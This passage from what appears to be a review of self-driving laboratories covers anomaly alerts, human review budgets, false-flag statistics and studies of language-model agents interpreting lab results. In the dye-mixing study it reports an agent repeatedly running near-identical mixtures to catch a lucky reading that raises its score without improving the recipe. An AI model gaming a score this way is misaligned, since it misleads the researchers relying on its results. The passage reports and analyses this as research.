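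*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes a safety monitor that runs separately from the model choosing the actions. It tracks how close the temperature, the contact force and the robot's distance from glassware are to their limits, and divides each margin by a fixed scale so that the margins can be compared. The monitor triggers a preset safe response if the smallest margin gets too low, or if a safety sensor's data is invalid or out of date. A missing temperature reading has to be treated as a possible emergency, unlike a missing yield, which can wait for a retry.

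The proposal also allows a ban on automatic retries of steps that can't be undone. The proposed measures of the monitor's performance are how many dangerous actions it catches, how often it blocks normal ones, and how quickly it reaches a safe state. Most of this system still needs testing on real hardware.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) argues for several independent barriers between an AI system's planning errors and physical harm, because current models have critical gaps in safety awareness. So it would be unwise to let the agent that interprets anomalies also decide whether they are dangerous. (A later section covers limits on an agent's authority.)

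Stopping an experiment must leave it in a safe state, which doesn't always mean switching everything off. A hot reaction, for example, may still need cooling and stirring. In Liu's system, the emergency stop blocks new measurements but lets the one in progress finish. The researchers never had to use it during their campaign.

Some faults need a person to fix them as well as assess them. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "escalated fault" for severe errors that need immediate human intervention, such as a dropped vial. In that study, people recovered the vial by steering the robot arm remotely using a camera view, which would keep the operators away from a spill. Once the laboratory is safe, it should keep the sample if it can, because an unexpected release of heat could come from a new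 reaction rather than a fault.

### What an alert must contain

One of Müller's experiments shows how little a person can tell from the objective value alone. The first run of the light-driven reaction returned a yield of exactly zero, and the software marked the analysis as valid. Either no product had formed or the software had missed the product's peak. The operator asked the agent to investigate, and it fetched the raw spectrum while the campaign continued. The spectrum had no real peak where the product should have been, but it had a strong one elsewhere, which the agent identified as a possible by-product. The zero was therefore genuine, but an alert containing only the yield would have omitted the strong peak, the most interesting part of the result.

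Raw data can also reveal a fault that a retry would not fix. In the same team's droplet experiments, two measurements failed because the backlight had shifted slightly and the software could not trace the droplet's outline. The experimentalist found the cause, but the agent received only missing values.

For a person to judge an anomaly, an alert should contain:

- **The result and the expectation.** This means the prediction with its uncertainty, and the results of similar runs. A surprise score of 34.5 nats means little by itself.
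- **The raw measurement.** A photograph is worth including even if no software uses it. Peng notes that chemists working by hand notice color, the texture of a solid and clogging, which often never become recorded variables.
- **The actual conditions.** These include sensor readings as well as commanded settings, with times, calibration dates, reagent batches and a warning about any missing or outdated data.
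- **The checks so far.** The reviewer needs to know which ones failed and which ones nobody has run.
- **The possible explanations.** An agent can suggest these, but the alert should keep them separate from the measurements.
- **The time available.** This covers what the machines are doing now, how long the sample will last, and what the next test would cost.

For the reading of 90, a useful alert might be:

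> Run 41 gave 90, against a prediction of 50 ± 5. The 12 nearest runs all gave less than 60. A repeat with fresh material gave 88, and the reference solution gave 60, as it should. Run 41 and the repeat are the only runs that used a bottle of reagent opened this morning. The spectrum and photographs are attached, and the flasks will stay in the rack until Friday. The suggested test is to run the same recipe with the old bottle, which would take 40 minutes.

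A chemist could read this in a minute or two and approve the test. If the old bottle gives a yield of 50, the next step is to find out what is in the new one, since an impurity that nearly doubles the yield could also be a discovery.

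## Human review when experiments outpace people

A chemist can read a good alert in a minute or two, but finding the cause of an anomaly takes longer, and a fast laboratory may flag dozens a day. Schrier and colleagues think that having software pick out anomalies and a person review them is often sufficient, "as long as the anomalies are rare". How rare they are depends on how many results the machines produce and how often the software flags an ordinary one.

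### How many flags a day

Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of ordinary results and a proper review takes half an hour. The table applies these rates to laboratories from earlier sections and to two round numbers:

| Source of results | Results a day | False flags a day | Review time a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perovskite robot (8,470 reactions in 20 months) | 14 | 0.14 | 4 minutes |
| Glasgow droplet robot | 300 | 3 | 1.5 hours |
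| 30 experiments an hour, around the clock | 720 | 7 | 3.6 hours |
| 10,000 experiments a day | 10,000 | 100 | 50 hours |
| 2-second X-ray measurements, back to back | 43,200 | 432 | 216 hours |

Thirty experiments an hour is twice the rate at which Sargent's robots tested catalysts. Canty, Bennett and colleagues point out in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that making and purifying a material can take hours, while recording a spectrum can take seconds. So laboratories that make a new sample for every result mostly still meet Schrier's condition, but those that take thousands of measurements from one sample may not.

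Checking more properties per experiment also raises the number of flags. If software checks 20 properties of each sample, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, about 18% of ordinary samples will get at least one. The robot running 30 experiments an hour would then flag 131 samples a day instead of 7. This complicates Schrier and colleagues' advice to measure as many properties as possible. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) calls for these laboratories to run more experiments per unit time and get more information from each, and either change will produce more flags.

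### Mostly false, and still worth reading

Now suppose that one result in 10,000 is a real discovery and the software flags 90% of those. The share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f}$$

where $r$ is the rate of discoveries (0.0001), $s$ is the chance of flagging one (0.9) and $f$ is the false-flag rate (0.01). This comes to 0.9%, or one real flag in 112. The number of experiments doesn't appear in the formula, so a faster robot produces more flags of the same quality.

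Under the last section's rule, an anomaly deserved a review if its chance of being real was at least 0.5%. All of these flags meet that threshold, but one person working eight hours can review only 16 a day. At 10,000 experiments a day, the laboratory would need more than six full-time reviewers. Without them, each review displaces another, so the sensible policy is to review the 16 flags expected to yield the most per hour of review.

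If nothing distinguishes the promising flags, one reviewer at the faster laboratory reaches a real discovery about once a week. With the slower robot, the reviewer can check all seven flags a day and reaches one about every 15 days. The faster laboratory therefore runs 14 times as many experiments to make about twice as many discoveries. One reviewer can keep up with the flags from roughly 1,600 experiments a day, and running more than that adds no discoveries unless the flags get better.

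### Why the backlog grows

If $\lambda$ flags arrive each day and reviewers clear $\mu$, the backlog after $t$ days is

$$B(t) = (\lambda - \mu)\,t \qquad \text{when } \lambda > \mu$$

With 101 flags and 16 reviews a day, the backlog grows by 85 a day and reaches about 2,500 after a month. If the reviewer takes the oldest flag first, one raised on day 30 will wait another 159 days, by which time the sample will probably be gone. Taking the newest first keeps reviews timely, but the reviewer will never reach most of the older flags.

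Delays start before the reviewer runs out of time, because flags arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and the review times vary in the standard way (an exponential distribution), the average wait is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times 30 \text{ minutes}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lambda}{\mu}$$

A reviewer who is busy half the time gets to a flag after half an hour on average. The average wait rises to 4.5 working hours when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and to nearly 50 at 99%. A laboratory that wants answers while its samples are fresh therefore has to leave its expert reviewers some idle time, even though that is hard to justify.

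Scientists in general already report something like this. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, to stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A quarter of seven hours is an hour and three-quarters, enough time for three or four reviews of the kind assumed here.

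Hall notes that the survey may overrepresent frequent AI users because its scientists came from online panels. It also covers science as a whole, where the new bottleneck is often the experiment itself. A self-driving laboratory relieves that bottleneck, so work is more likely to queue at the next stage, where someone has to interpret the results. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues more broadly that selection and validation become harder constraints once reasoning is abundant.

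### Colliders: set the budget first

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, have far more data to handle. CMS, one of the LHC's detectors, must process 40 million collision events a second. Electronics called the level-1 trigger cut that to 100,000 a second and have 3.8 microseconds for each decision, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). Most triggers select events that match patterns physicists expected, and nobody can recover a rejected event.

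CMS has therefore added two anomaly triggers, AXOL1TL and CICADA, described in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026). Physicists trained both on randomly selected collisions, without specifying what new physics might look like, so that unusual events get high scores. In 2024 the triggers selected more than four billion events for storage. Events that no other trigger selected accounted for less than 1% of the level-1 rate.

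Nobody could review these events one at a time. CICADA has its own budget of about 150 events a second, or about 13 million in a full day, according to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026). Physicists instead look for patterns across many events. In CMS's first search of this kind, which used ordinary recorded data from 2016 to 2018, they kept the most anomalous 1% of events and looked for a bump in the distribution of masses. None of the five methods they used found anything above 2.9 standard deviations, which is too little to count as evidence of a new particle. As of September 2026, the next step was still to search the four billion events collected by the anomaly triggers. The triggers can collect unusual data, but there is no evidence yet that they lead to discoveries.

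Laboratories could set a similar budget for human review. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that ATLAS, another LHC detector, runs its anomaly trigger at 1 event a second in the first stage and 0.1 in the second, and that its physicists are working toward 500 and 10. The chosen rate determines the score an event needs to pass. A fixed rate also makes anomaly-detection algorithms easier to compare. At the same total rate, the fifth version of AXOL1TL caught a larger share of most simulated signals than the fourth. A laboratory could likewise compare two surprise measures by counting how many known effects each finds in 16 reviews.

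Even with a review budget, one kind of anomaly can take up every slot. *DECADE* (2025) reports that existing anomaly triggers favor high-momentum events and miss softer ones, and proposes adjusting the threshold so that it no longer depends on momentum. The laboratory equivalent would be a separate threshold for each type of experiment, so that the noisiest type doesn't use up the reviewer's time.

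Two differences limit the comparison. A laboratory can usually store its raw data, so an unreviewed result isn't lost for good. But a new particle would show up as an excess over many events, while a chemical discovery may be in a single vial, so searching for an excess would not have found Plunkett's powder.

### Telescopes: ten candidates a night

Astronomers do look at individual flags. The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey that repeatedly photographs the same parts of the sky, produces hundreds of thousands of new candidates a night. Fink, a service that sorts them, ranks them with an isolation forest (one of the novelty scores described earlier) and sends the ten most anomalous to experts by instant message (Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues, *Anomaly detection in Fink*, 2026). In its first year, this process found 33 supernovae, 30 of them previously unreported, and nine new dwarf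 novae, which are stars that flare up repeatedly.

This is good evidence that a small fixed number of reviews can be productive, though the yield can still be low. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues also describe a test of another service in which 12 experts inspected 150 candidates and found 7 (4.7%) scientifically interesting, about five times the yield in the invented laboratory above.

An archive allows an even more selective search. O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, used software to rank small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive in two to three days. They inspected the top 5,000 by eye, about one image in 20,000, and report 1,176 new anomalies from the project. But an astronomer can often recognize two colliding galaxies at a glance, while a chemist with an odd yield has to read logs and spectra and perhaps run a test,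 so a laboratory whose software ranked results equally well would still review far fewer of them.

### Hospitals: what false alarms do to people

Research on alarm fatigue, the tendency of hospital staff to respond less to alarms when most are false, suggests that reviewers become less careful as the week's reviews add up. The calculations so far don't account for this. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from monitors on 77 intensive-care beds. They checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged 89% of them false.

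Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*. On the ordinary ward, 99% of alarms required no action. Nurses' response times rose with the number of such alarms they had faced in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so busy shifts could account for some of the delay.

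In the invented laboratory, 99.1% of flags are false, much as on the ward. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99.1% of the time, and it might be months before anyone noticed. Laboratories have an advantage over the ward because most scientific anomalies can wait, so a reviewer can go through them in one sitting instead of being interrupted for each one. Warnings about overheating or leaks can't wait, so they need a channel that scientific flags never use.

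### Controlling the false discovery rate

One remedy is to make the software stricter as the number of results grows. A procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are false. For $N$ results and a target rate $\alpha$, it works like this:

1. Calculate a p-value for each result, the chance that noise alone would give a reading at least that extreme.
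2. Sort the results from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Find the last position $k$ at which the p-value is no more than $k\alpha/N$.
4. Flag the first $k$ results.

With 10,000 results and a 10% target, a single real effect needs a p-value below one in 100,000, or about 4.4 standard deviations. The original 1% cutoff was 2.6. To see the cost, suppose the noise is normal and a real effect shifts the reading by 3.9 standard deviations on average, which is what it takes for the 1% cutoff to catch 90% of them:

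| Cutoff | False flags a day | Real effects caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag 1% of ordinary results | 100 | 90% |
| Flag 0.16%, to fill one reviewer's day | 16 | 76% |
| Hold the false discovery rate to 10% | Fewer than 1 | About 29% |

The strict procedure leaves the reviewer idle most days and misses more than two-thirds of the discoveries. It makes sense for deciding which results to publish, where a false claim does more harm. The procedure in the middle row is much better for deciding which results to look at, even though about 95% of its flags are false.

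The guarantee also depends on the noise model. If ordinary readings follow the heavy-tailed Student-t distribution from an earlier section, with 4 degrees of freedom and the same scale, about 1.2% of them will fall more than 4.4 units from the center. The strict cutoff then gives about 116 false flags a day. The procedure also protects only against flags caused by noise. A clogged needle produces readings that noise almost never would, so they are easily flagged.

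### Grouping similar flags

Faults like the clogged needle tend to produce many flags at once, so it helps to group related flags and review them together. Suppose 60 of the day's 100 flags come from the needle, 25 from a fading lamp and 15 from unrelated causes. If software groups them by instrument, time and reagent batch, reviewers have 17 cases to check, which takes 8.5 hours instead of 50.

Grouping can also reveal effects that no single flag would show. Humidity's effect on the perovskites became visible only across thousands of runs, and CMS's bump search uses the same principle. Fink does a simple version of this by showing how often an object has been in the top ten over the past 90 days.

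A real effect can end up in a group of faults. If one of the 60 "needle" readings was low because of a new reaction, a reviewer who opens one example at random has a 1 in 60 chance of seeing it. Showing two examples from each group, the most typical and the one that fits worst, would help. A reviewer who dismisses the whole group should also have the affected recipes rerun once the needle is clean.

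### Rankings that learn from reviewers

Software can also learn which flags reviewers care about. In Astronomaly, a program for finding anomalies in astronomical data, a user scores a small number of objects for interest, and the program predicts scores for the rest and re-sorts the list. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that this is necessary because many objects, such as image artifacts, look anomalous to an algorithm without being interesting. The program moves these to the bottom of the list.

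This works well when the reviewers can recognize what matters. When they can't, their answers teach the program to hide it. Suppose a simple program scores each type of flag as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1 + \text{"interesting" answers}}{2 + \text{all answers}}$$

and the reviewer has time only for types that score above 0.3. A new effect starts at 0.5. It looks so much like a familiar fault that the reviewer recognizes it only 20% of the time. After one dismissal its score is 0.33, and after two it is 0.25, too low for anyone to see it again. The chance of two dismissals in a row is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

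If the program had not learned from the reviewer's answers, the reviewer would have kept seeing the effect. The chance of missing it ten times in a row would be 11% if each look were independent. Instead, two ordinary mistakes led to a permanent one, because the program gets no further answers that could correct it. The reviewer sees fewer dull flags and so has good reason to think the ranking has improved. When Elliott Moore attributed the blinking star in the Crab Nebula to twinkling, the mistake affected one star on one night. A program trained on that answer would have ranked other blinking stars lower too.

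The Hubble search shows how reviewers' answers shape what a program finds. O'Ryan and Gómez started with three images of edge-on protoplanetary disks, the dusty disks in which planets form. As they labeled other odd objects, the training set grew to 375 anomalies, including 178 galaxy mergers. The finished search found 417 new mergers and no new disks. They attribute the lack of new disks partly to the archive, which has few images of such disks in the color they used. They also made sure the program gave low scores to dense star fields, which were wrongly listed in the archive as single objects. That was sensible, but anything strange inside a star field would probably rank low too.

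Some designs reduce the danger. *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (2026) reports that Astronomaly can still explore regions where reviewers have scored few objects. This helps with types of object nobody has scored, but less with types that reviewers have wrongly called boring. Laboratories could add an "I don't know" button that leaves the score unchanged, and let old dismissals lose weight over time. Running several detectors, each with its own share of the reviews, should also help. *Anomaly Hunter for Alerts (AHA)* (2026) found that separate models for different kinds of sky-survey data picked out distinct anomalies and gave better coverage than one combined model.

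Accuracy tests may not reveal the problem. *Finding radio transients with anomaly detection and active learning* (2024) compares Astronomaly's rankings with verified votes from volunteers and treats those votes as the absolute truth. This is a practical test, but if the volunteers missed an object that the program ranked highly, the test would count the ranking as an error. The paper also stresses that Astronomaly only ranks objects and does not classify them as anomalous. But a reviewer with time for only 16 flags would not reach an object ranked 5,000th.

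### Auditing what nobody flagged

The remaining safeguard is to reserve some reviews for results chosen at random, as the last section suggested. Its value depends heavily on which results the laboratory samples. In the example with 10,000 experiments a day, the software misses one discovery every ten days, among that period's roughly 99,000 unflagged results. Two random audits of unflagged results a day would find one missed discovery every 136 years. Two random audits a day of flags that a faulty ranking had pushed down the list could find a discovery in about 56 days, because one flag in 112 is real.

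Audits of unflagged results are better at catching broken software than rare discoveries. If a detector has started missing a class of odd results that makes up 1% of the total, 300 random audits have a 95% chance of including at least one, which takes five months at two audits a day. The auditor also has to recognize the result as odd, so the best auditor is someone who isn't the usual reviewer and can't see the score.

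Testing the system with known effects is a quicker way to measure what it misses. CMS physicists ran one of their anomaly methods on data containing top quarks, a well-known particle, without labeling them. The method picked them out, and the physicists could measure the particle's mass and other properties from the anomalous events. A laboratory could plant 50 vials with a known but unannounced effect among its ordinary samples. If 45 reach a reviewer who recognizes them, the catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. However, people can plant only effects they already know, and a ranking trained on their answers will probably do best on those effects.

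An unread backlog still has some value. If a laboratory has kept its raw data, it could search thousands of old flags in minutes for anything resembling a newly recognized effect. Jocelyn Bell Burnell did this by hand with her old charts. But someone has to recognize the first example. Hiring more reviewers would make that more likely. Having a language model read every flag first would be a cheaper way to do so, provided that it can tell an unfamiliar effect from a known fault.

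## Language-model agents as interpreters of unexpected results

An optimizer usually receives one number from each experiment. A language-model agent, in which a large language model plans steps, uses tools and interprets results, can also read the spectrum, the photographs, the instrument log and the published literature. If a flask gives exactly the predicted yield but the liquid turns bright blue, an agent can record the color, look up whether anyone has reported it, and suggest a test. So far, agents have been fairly good at diagnosing visible problems but much worse at noticing things nobody had asked about.

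### Turning observations into claims

Yao and colleagues built their system, SciLink, to catch results that an optimizer would ignore. They don't ask a language model to measure raw images, which they consider inefficient and potentially inaccurate. Specialized models take the measurements, and language models do most of the rest:

1. A language model inspects the data, chooses an analysis tool and sets its parameters. For an atomic-resolution image, the tool is a group of neural networks that locate every column of atoms.
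2. The language model reads the measurements and writes short claims that an experiment could prove wrong. These cover all the observations, including ones unrelated to the purpose of the experiment.
3. Software turns each claim into a question, such as whether anyone has seen a particular defect in a particular crystal.
4. A second agent searches the literature and reports what it found.
5. Another language model reads that report and scores the claim. A 1 is textbook knowledge, a 2 is already published, a 3 resembles published work without matching it, a 4 is a high-impact insight into one system, and a 5 challenges established theory.

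The system can then recommend further measurements or prepare a simulation. Yao and colleagues give three examples:

| Data | Claim | Score | Recommended next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image of a one-layer crystal of molybdenum disulfide | Missing sulfur atoms line up in long rows | 2 | Simulate the defect |
| Image of a disordered graphene oxide sheet | High-current regions come from leftover oxygen or defects and, after a hint from an expert, from wrinkles | 3 | Simulate both explanations |
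| Light-emission map of an organic semiconductor film | The film separates into distinct regions at the nanometer scale | 2 | Scan the brightest spots in 5-nanometer steps |

They say the examples are meant to demonstrate the system, not to report new discoveries. A proper test would need a large amount of unpublished data, which they didn't have. The third example is still encouraging, because the agent suggested that a familiar effect might have unfamiliar structure and proposed a measurement to check.

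The main weakness is that an unpublished claim isn't necessarily important, or even true. The top two grades are supposed to reflect importance, but the scoring model works from a literature report, which mostly shows what other people have published. It could therefore give a high grade to a trivial detail, such as the exact number of defects in one image, or to a pattern caused by a misaligned detector. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis agents sometimes over-interpret data, and that their search agent couldn't read figures, so it could miss a known result that appears only in a graph.

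Suppose a laboratory generates 1,000 claims, of which 900 are known facts, 80 are errors and 20 are new effects. A search finds precedents for 95% of the known facts, 10% of the errors and none of the new effects. That leaves 45 known facts, 72 errors and 20 new effects that all look novel. About one in seven of these is a new effect, compared with one in 50 before the search. A novelty score used alone will therefore select mostly errors, though the usual checks for faults would remove many of them.

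It can also give a low score to an important observation. For example, the metallic behavior of the copper oxides was already in the literature before anyone found superconductivity in them, so a claim about it would have scored a 2.

### Asking what surprised the model

Another way to choose among claims is to compare each result with what the language model expected. In *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o proposes hypotheses about a dataset and writes code to test them. The program asks the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, shows it the test result, and asks again. It turns each set of answers into an average belief and counts the result as surprising if the average crosses 50% between the two sets. It calculates the size of the surprise as Bayesian surprise, the measure of changed beliefs from an earlier section.

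Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the test and once out of 10 afterwards. Its average belief falls from 75% to 45%, which counts as a surprise. If it had answered "true" four times afterwards, the average would have fallen only to 59%, which would not count as a surprise.

The program then spends more of its budget on lines of inquiry that have produced surprises, while still trying neglected ones. Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search strategies did. In a study of more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the findings that surprised the model also surprised human experts.

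This figure leaves out results that surprised the experts but not the model, so it is not an overall agreement rate. The model's surprise would be a very good filter if only 10% of the results that did not surprise it surprised experts, but nearly useless if 60% did.

Agarwal and colleagues used only existing data, and their model judged only hypotheses it had generated. Plunkett's white powder did not come from testing a hypothesis, so this approach might not cover a result like it. A laboratory could address this by combining the two systems. SciLink would write a claim about everything it measures, and a model that hasn't seen the data would estimate how likely each claim is.

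### An agent that supervises an optimizer

La Agente Óptima, the laboratory agent of Möller and colleagues, leaves most routine choices to ordinary Bayesian optimization. A specialist agent writes a program that runs the campaign, and a monitor alerts the coordinating agent when something changes. The coordinating agent can then read the raw results, revise the program, change the search space or propose an experiment itself.

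In the contact-angle campaign described earlier, a robot mixed ethanol and a detergent. The specialist's first program recorded every failed run as 180°, the worst possible angle. One run failed because it called for 60% ethanol, which the robot could not make from its stock solutions. The next eight suggestions were all below 20% ethanol. Later, two measurements failed at 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best results so far, and the program recorded those as 180° too. The surrogate model therefore learned to avoid the most promising region.

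The agent reviewed the results and worked out that the 180° entries were the problem. With the operator's approval, it started a new campaign from the 18 valid measurements, so the robot didn't have to repeat them. It also stopped counting failures as 180° and introduced the retry rule described earlier. No measurement failed in the next five runs, so the retry rule was never tested.

Counting failures as the worst value had worked for the gallium oxide team, but here the shifted backlight, not the settings, caused two of the three failures.

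The agent made similar diagnoses in purely computational searches. In one, only 420 of 2,800 combinations of building blocks for a porous material were valid. The agent noticed that it was wasting its budget on impossible structures and rebuilt the search space around compatible parts. In another, 8 of 14 cobalt catalysts failed their evaluations, and the agent traced most of the failures to unconverged calculations rather than to the catalysts themselves.

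A standard optimizer can't do these useful things, but in each case something was visibly failing. Even when the light-driven reaction gave zero yield, the agent examined the spectrum only after the operator asked it to. The agent also didn't clearly outperform human chemists. It reached a yield of 58.8% in 23 experiments, while a human-directed campaign reached 63.9% for the same spending on materials and later reached 70.9%.

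### Agents compared with Bayesian optimization

An agent can also replace the optimizer entirely. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with an optimizer on a robot that mixes red, yellow and blue dye with water. The goal was to match a target's light absorption at three wavelengths. For each of three targets, the team ran one campaign of 48 mixtures with each method. The agent was Claude Opus 5, with a Python environment for fitting models. The prompt called the inputs x and the outputs y so the agent could not rely on what it knew about color.

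| Target | Runs to match: Bayesian optimization | Runs to match: agent | Final error: Bayesian optimization | Final error: agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 | 0.029 | 0.010 |

The agent was faster every time, though the optimizer ended up closer on target 2. On the first two targets the agent led by 11 runs, but seven of those were due to the starting samples, because the optimizer began with 12 random mixtures and the agent with five planned ones. These results are promising but not conclusive, since each cell had only one campaign. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) reports a similar advantage on a set of optimization problems, where agents scored 0.569 and a fixed Gaussian-process optimizer scored 0.451. Searches that an agent started and a numerical optimizer took over scored 0.570, so the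 agent seems to contribute most early on. A laboratory that wanted help with anomalies would still need the agent later, since an odd result can occur on any run.

The agent's behavior between runs matters more here than its speed. It switched between several kinds of curve as data came in, checked whether the instrument was drifting, and tested whether the noise in different channels was related. A standard optimizer does none of this. Repeating a mixture is normally a way to check a result, but once the agent decided that the remaining error was noise, it kept repeating nearly identical mixtures to get a lucky reading, which would improve its score without improving the recipe. On target 3, it ran simulations to plan these repeats.

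There was also a real oddity that neither method could detect. The two final mixtures for target 2 were visibly different colors, even though they absorbed similar amounts of light at the three wavelengths. The agent could not see the plate and received only the three absorbance values.

An agent can notice an unexpected result only if results affect what it does. Möller and colleagues cite an experiment by Gupta and colleagues, who randomly shuffled the measured outcomes and found that their agents performed about as well as they had with the real outcomes. The agents were choosing candidates from prior knowledge, not from the data. In a catalysis campaign that Möller and colleagues also cite, a language model kept to a narrow range of formulations and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

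Qin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?*, found a related problem with an agent that designs molecules. Its score fell from 14.44 to 4.85 when they hid the names of the tasks and the reference compounds. A program that only retrieved known molecules, without a language model, scored 12.16. The molecule-designing agent used a small, older model, however, and the color-mixing agent clearly did learn from its measurements. The risk is probably greatest in familiar chemistry, where an agent has strong expectations to fall back on and a surprising result would mean the most.

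### Not seeing

An agent can miss an unexpected result that is already in its data by failing to notice it, by noticing it but carrying on with its plan, or by accepting an explanation that it hasn't tested. A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another, so it helps to look at them separately.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents would use a discovery that could hardly be more helpful. They took three sets of computer tasks and planted the complete solution to each task where the agent would probably come across it:

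| Tasks | Agent saw the solution | Agent used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | Over 90% | Under 7% |

In AppWorld, the help text listed a command and described it as returning the full solution. This text appeared in 97.5% of the runs of one model, gpt-oss-120b, which used the command in 0.5%. In the bug-fixing tasks, renaming the planted file didn't help, even when the new name included an instruction to read it first.

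To find out why, the team had another language model read the agent's reasoning that followed each sighting. In the runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the solution but didn't use it, it never mentioned the solution in its reasoning in 50% of cases on Terminal-Bench, 78% on AppWorld and 97% on SWE-Bench. In most of the other cases, it mentioned the solution and moved on. In at most 5% of cases, it said it preferred its own approach, and it never said it suspected a trap.

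Part of the gap may come from training against cheating, which could discourage agents from using an answer key without leaving any trace in their written reasoning. But this doesn't explain why a general reminder to reflect on recent observations raised the use of the solution from 37% to 53% on Terminal-Bench. In most cases, the more likely explanation is that agents look for the information they expect and pass over the rest, as Engländer and colleagues propose. A laboratory agent doing the same would open a log to check the temperature and ignore a line recording a change of solvent.

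### Seeing without pursuing

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, set a test that is closer to science. They put agents in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them only to explore freely and report what they learned. Fourteen versions of the room each had one altered law of physics, such as heavier objects falling more slowly or two balls swapping colors when they touched. The agents had up to 100 turns, in which they could push, throw and hold objects and build measuring devices.

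A run counted as a discovery only if the model stated the altered law correctly and its experiments supported the report. GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 8% to 31%.

In one room, a hidden force pushed a red ball north, but any push or throw switched the force off for ten seconds. GPT-6-Astra saw the red ball start moving by itself, postponed the collision test it had planned, measured the delay, and found that pushing a different ball reset the delay. Gemini-3.7-Flash saw much the same thing but continued with its original tests. It used only 11 of its 100 turns on average, so it usually stopped before it could follow anything up.

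Persistence alone wasn't enough either. Two of the models used about 90 turns per run and built working devices in every room, but discovered nothing. Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly in 16.7% of runs, the same rate at which GPT-6-Astra made a full discovery, but none of Claude Opus 5's reports passed the evidence check.

The headline rate probably understates how often agents noticed something, because the grading required the whole law, including which objects it applied to and what triggered it. One GPT-6-Astra report correctly said that the red balls it had tested attracted each other, but it failed because it did not establish how the force changed with distance or whether other red balls would behave the same way. Among GPT-6-Astra's reports, 98% passed the evidence check but only 19% got the law right, so its main difficulty was finishing the investigation.

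### Explaining away

It is reasonable to suspect first that an unexpected result has an ordinary cause. The molecular biologists whose meetings Dunbar recorded usually did so, but they then followed up most of their unexpected results. An agent fails when it accepts the ordinary explanation and stops investigating.

GPT-6-Astra nearly did this in the room with the red ball. The ball stopped after a push, and the agent concluded that no lasting force was acting on it. It corrected itself only because it was still watching when the ball started moving again. In another room, two balls swapped colors when they collided, which could mean either that colliding balls exchange colors or that each ball flips between red and blue. The agent tested these explanations, as an agent should test any explanation, ordinary or exciting. It collided two red balls, which would both have turned blue under the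 second rule, and they stayed red.

Agents can also propose an exciting explanation without enough evidence. Each model explored one room where physics was normal, and the graders rejected 36% of the resulting reports for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. For example, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a gray tile had low friction because a ball rolled farther on it. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could have caused the longer roll.

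*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tests whether agents question results during a long investigation. It turns 30 neuroscience papers into simulated research projects. The agent proposes a subtopic and a study, reads a written result, and then chooses to repeat the study, move on or draw a conclusion. At random, the simulation returns a plausible false result that contradicts the paper. The agent counts as catching the false result if it immediately asks to repeat the study.

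For comparison, Cui also showed models the false results in isolation and asked whether each was scientifically valid. Many models were right about half the time, as expected by chance. During a long investigation, they could catch an even smaller share of the false results. Cui calls this "cognitive tunneling" and suggests that maintaining a coherent story suppresses doubt.

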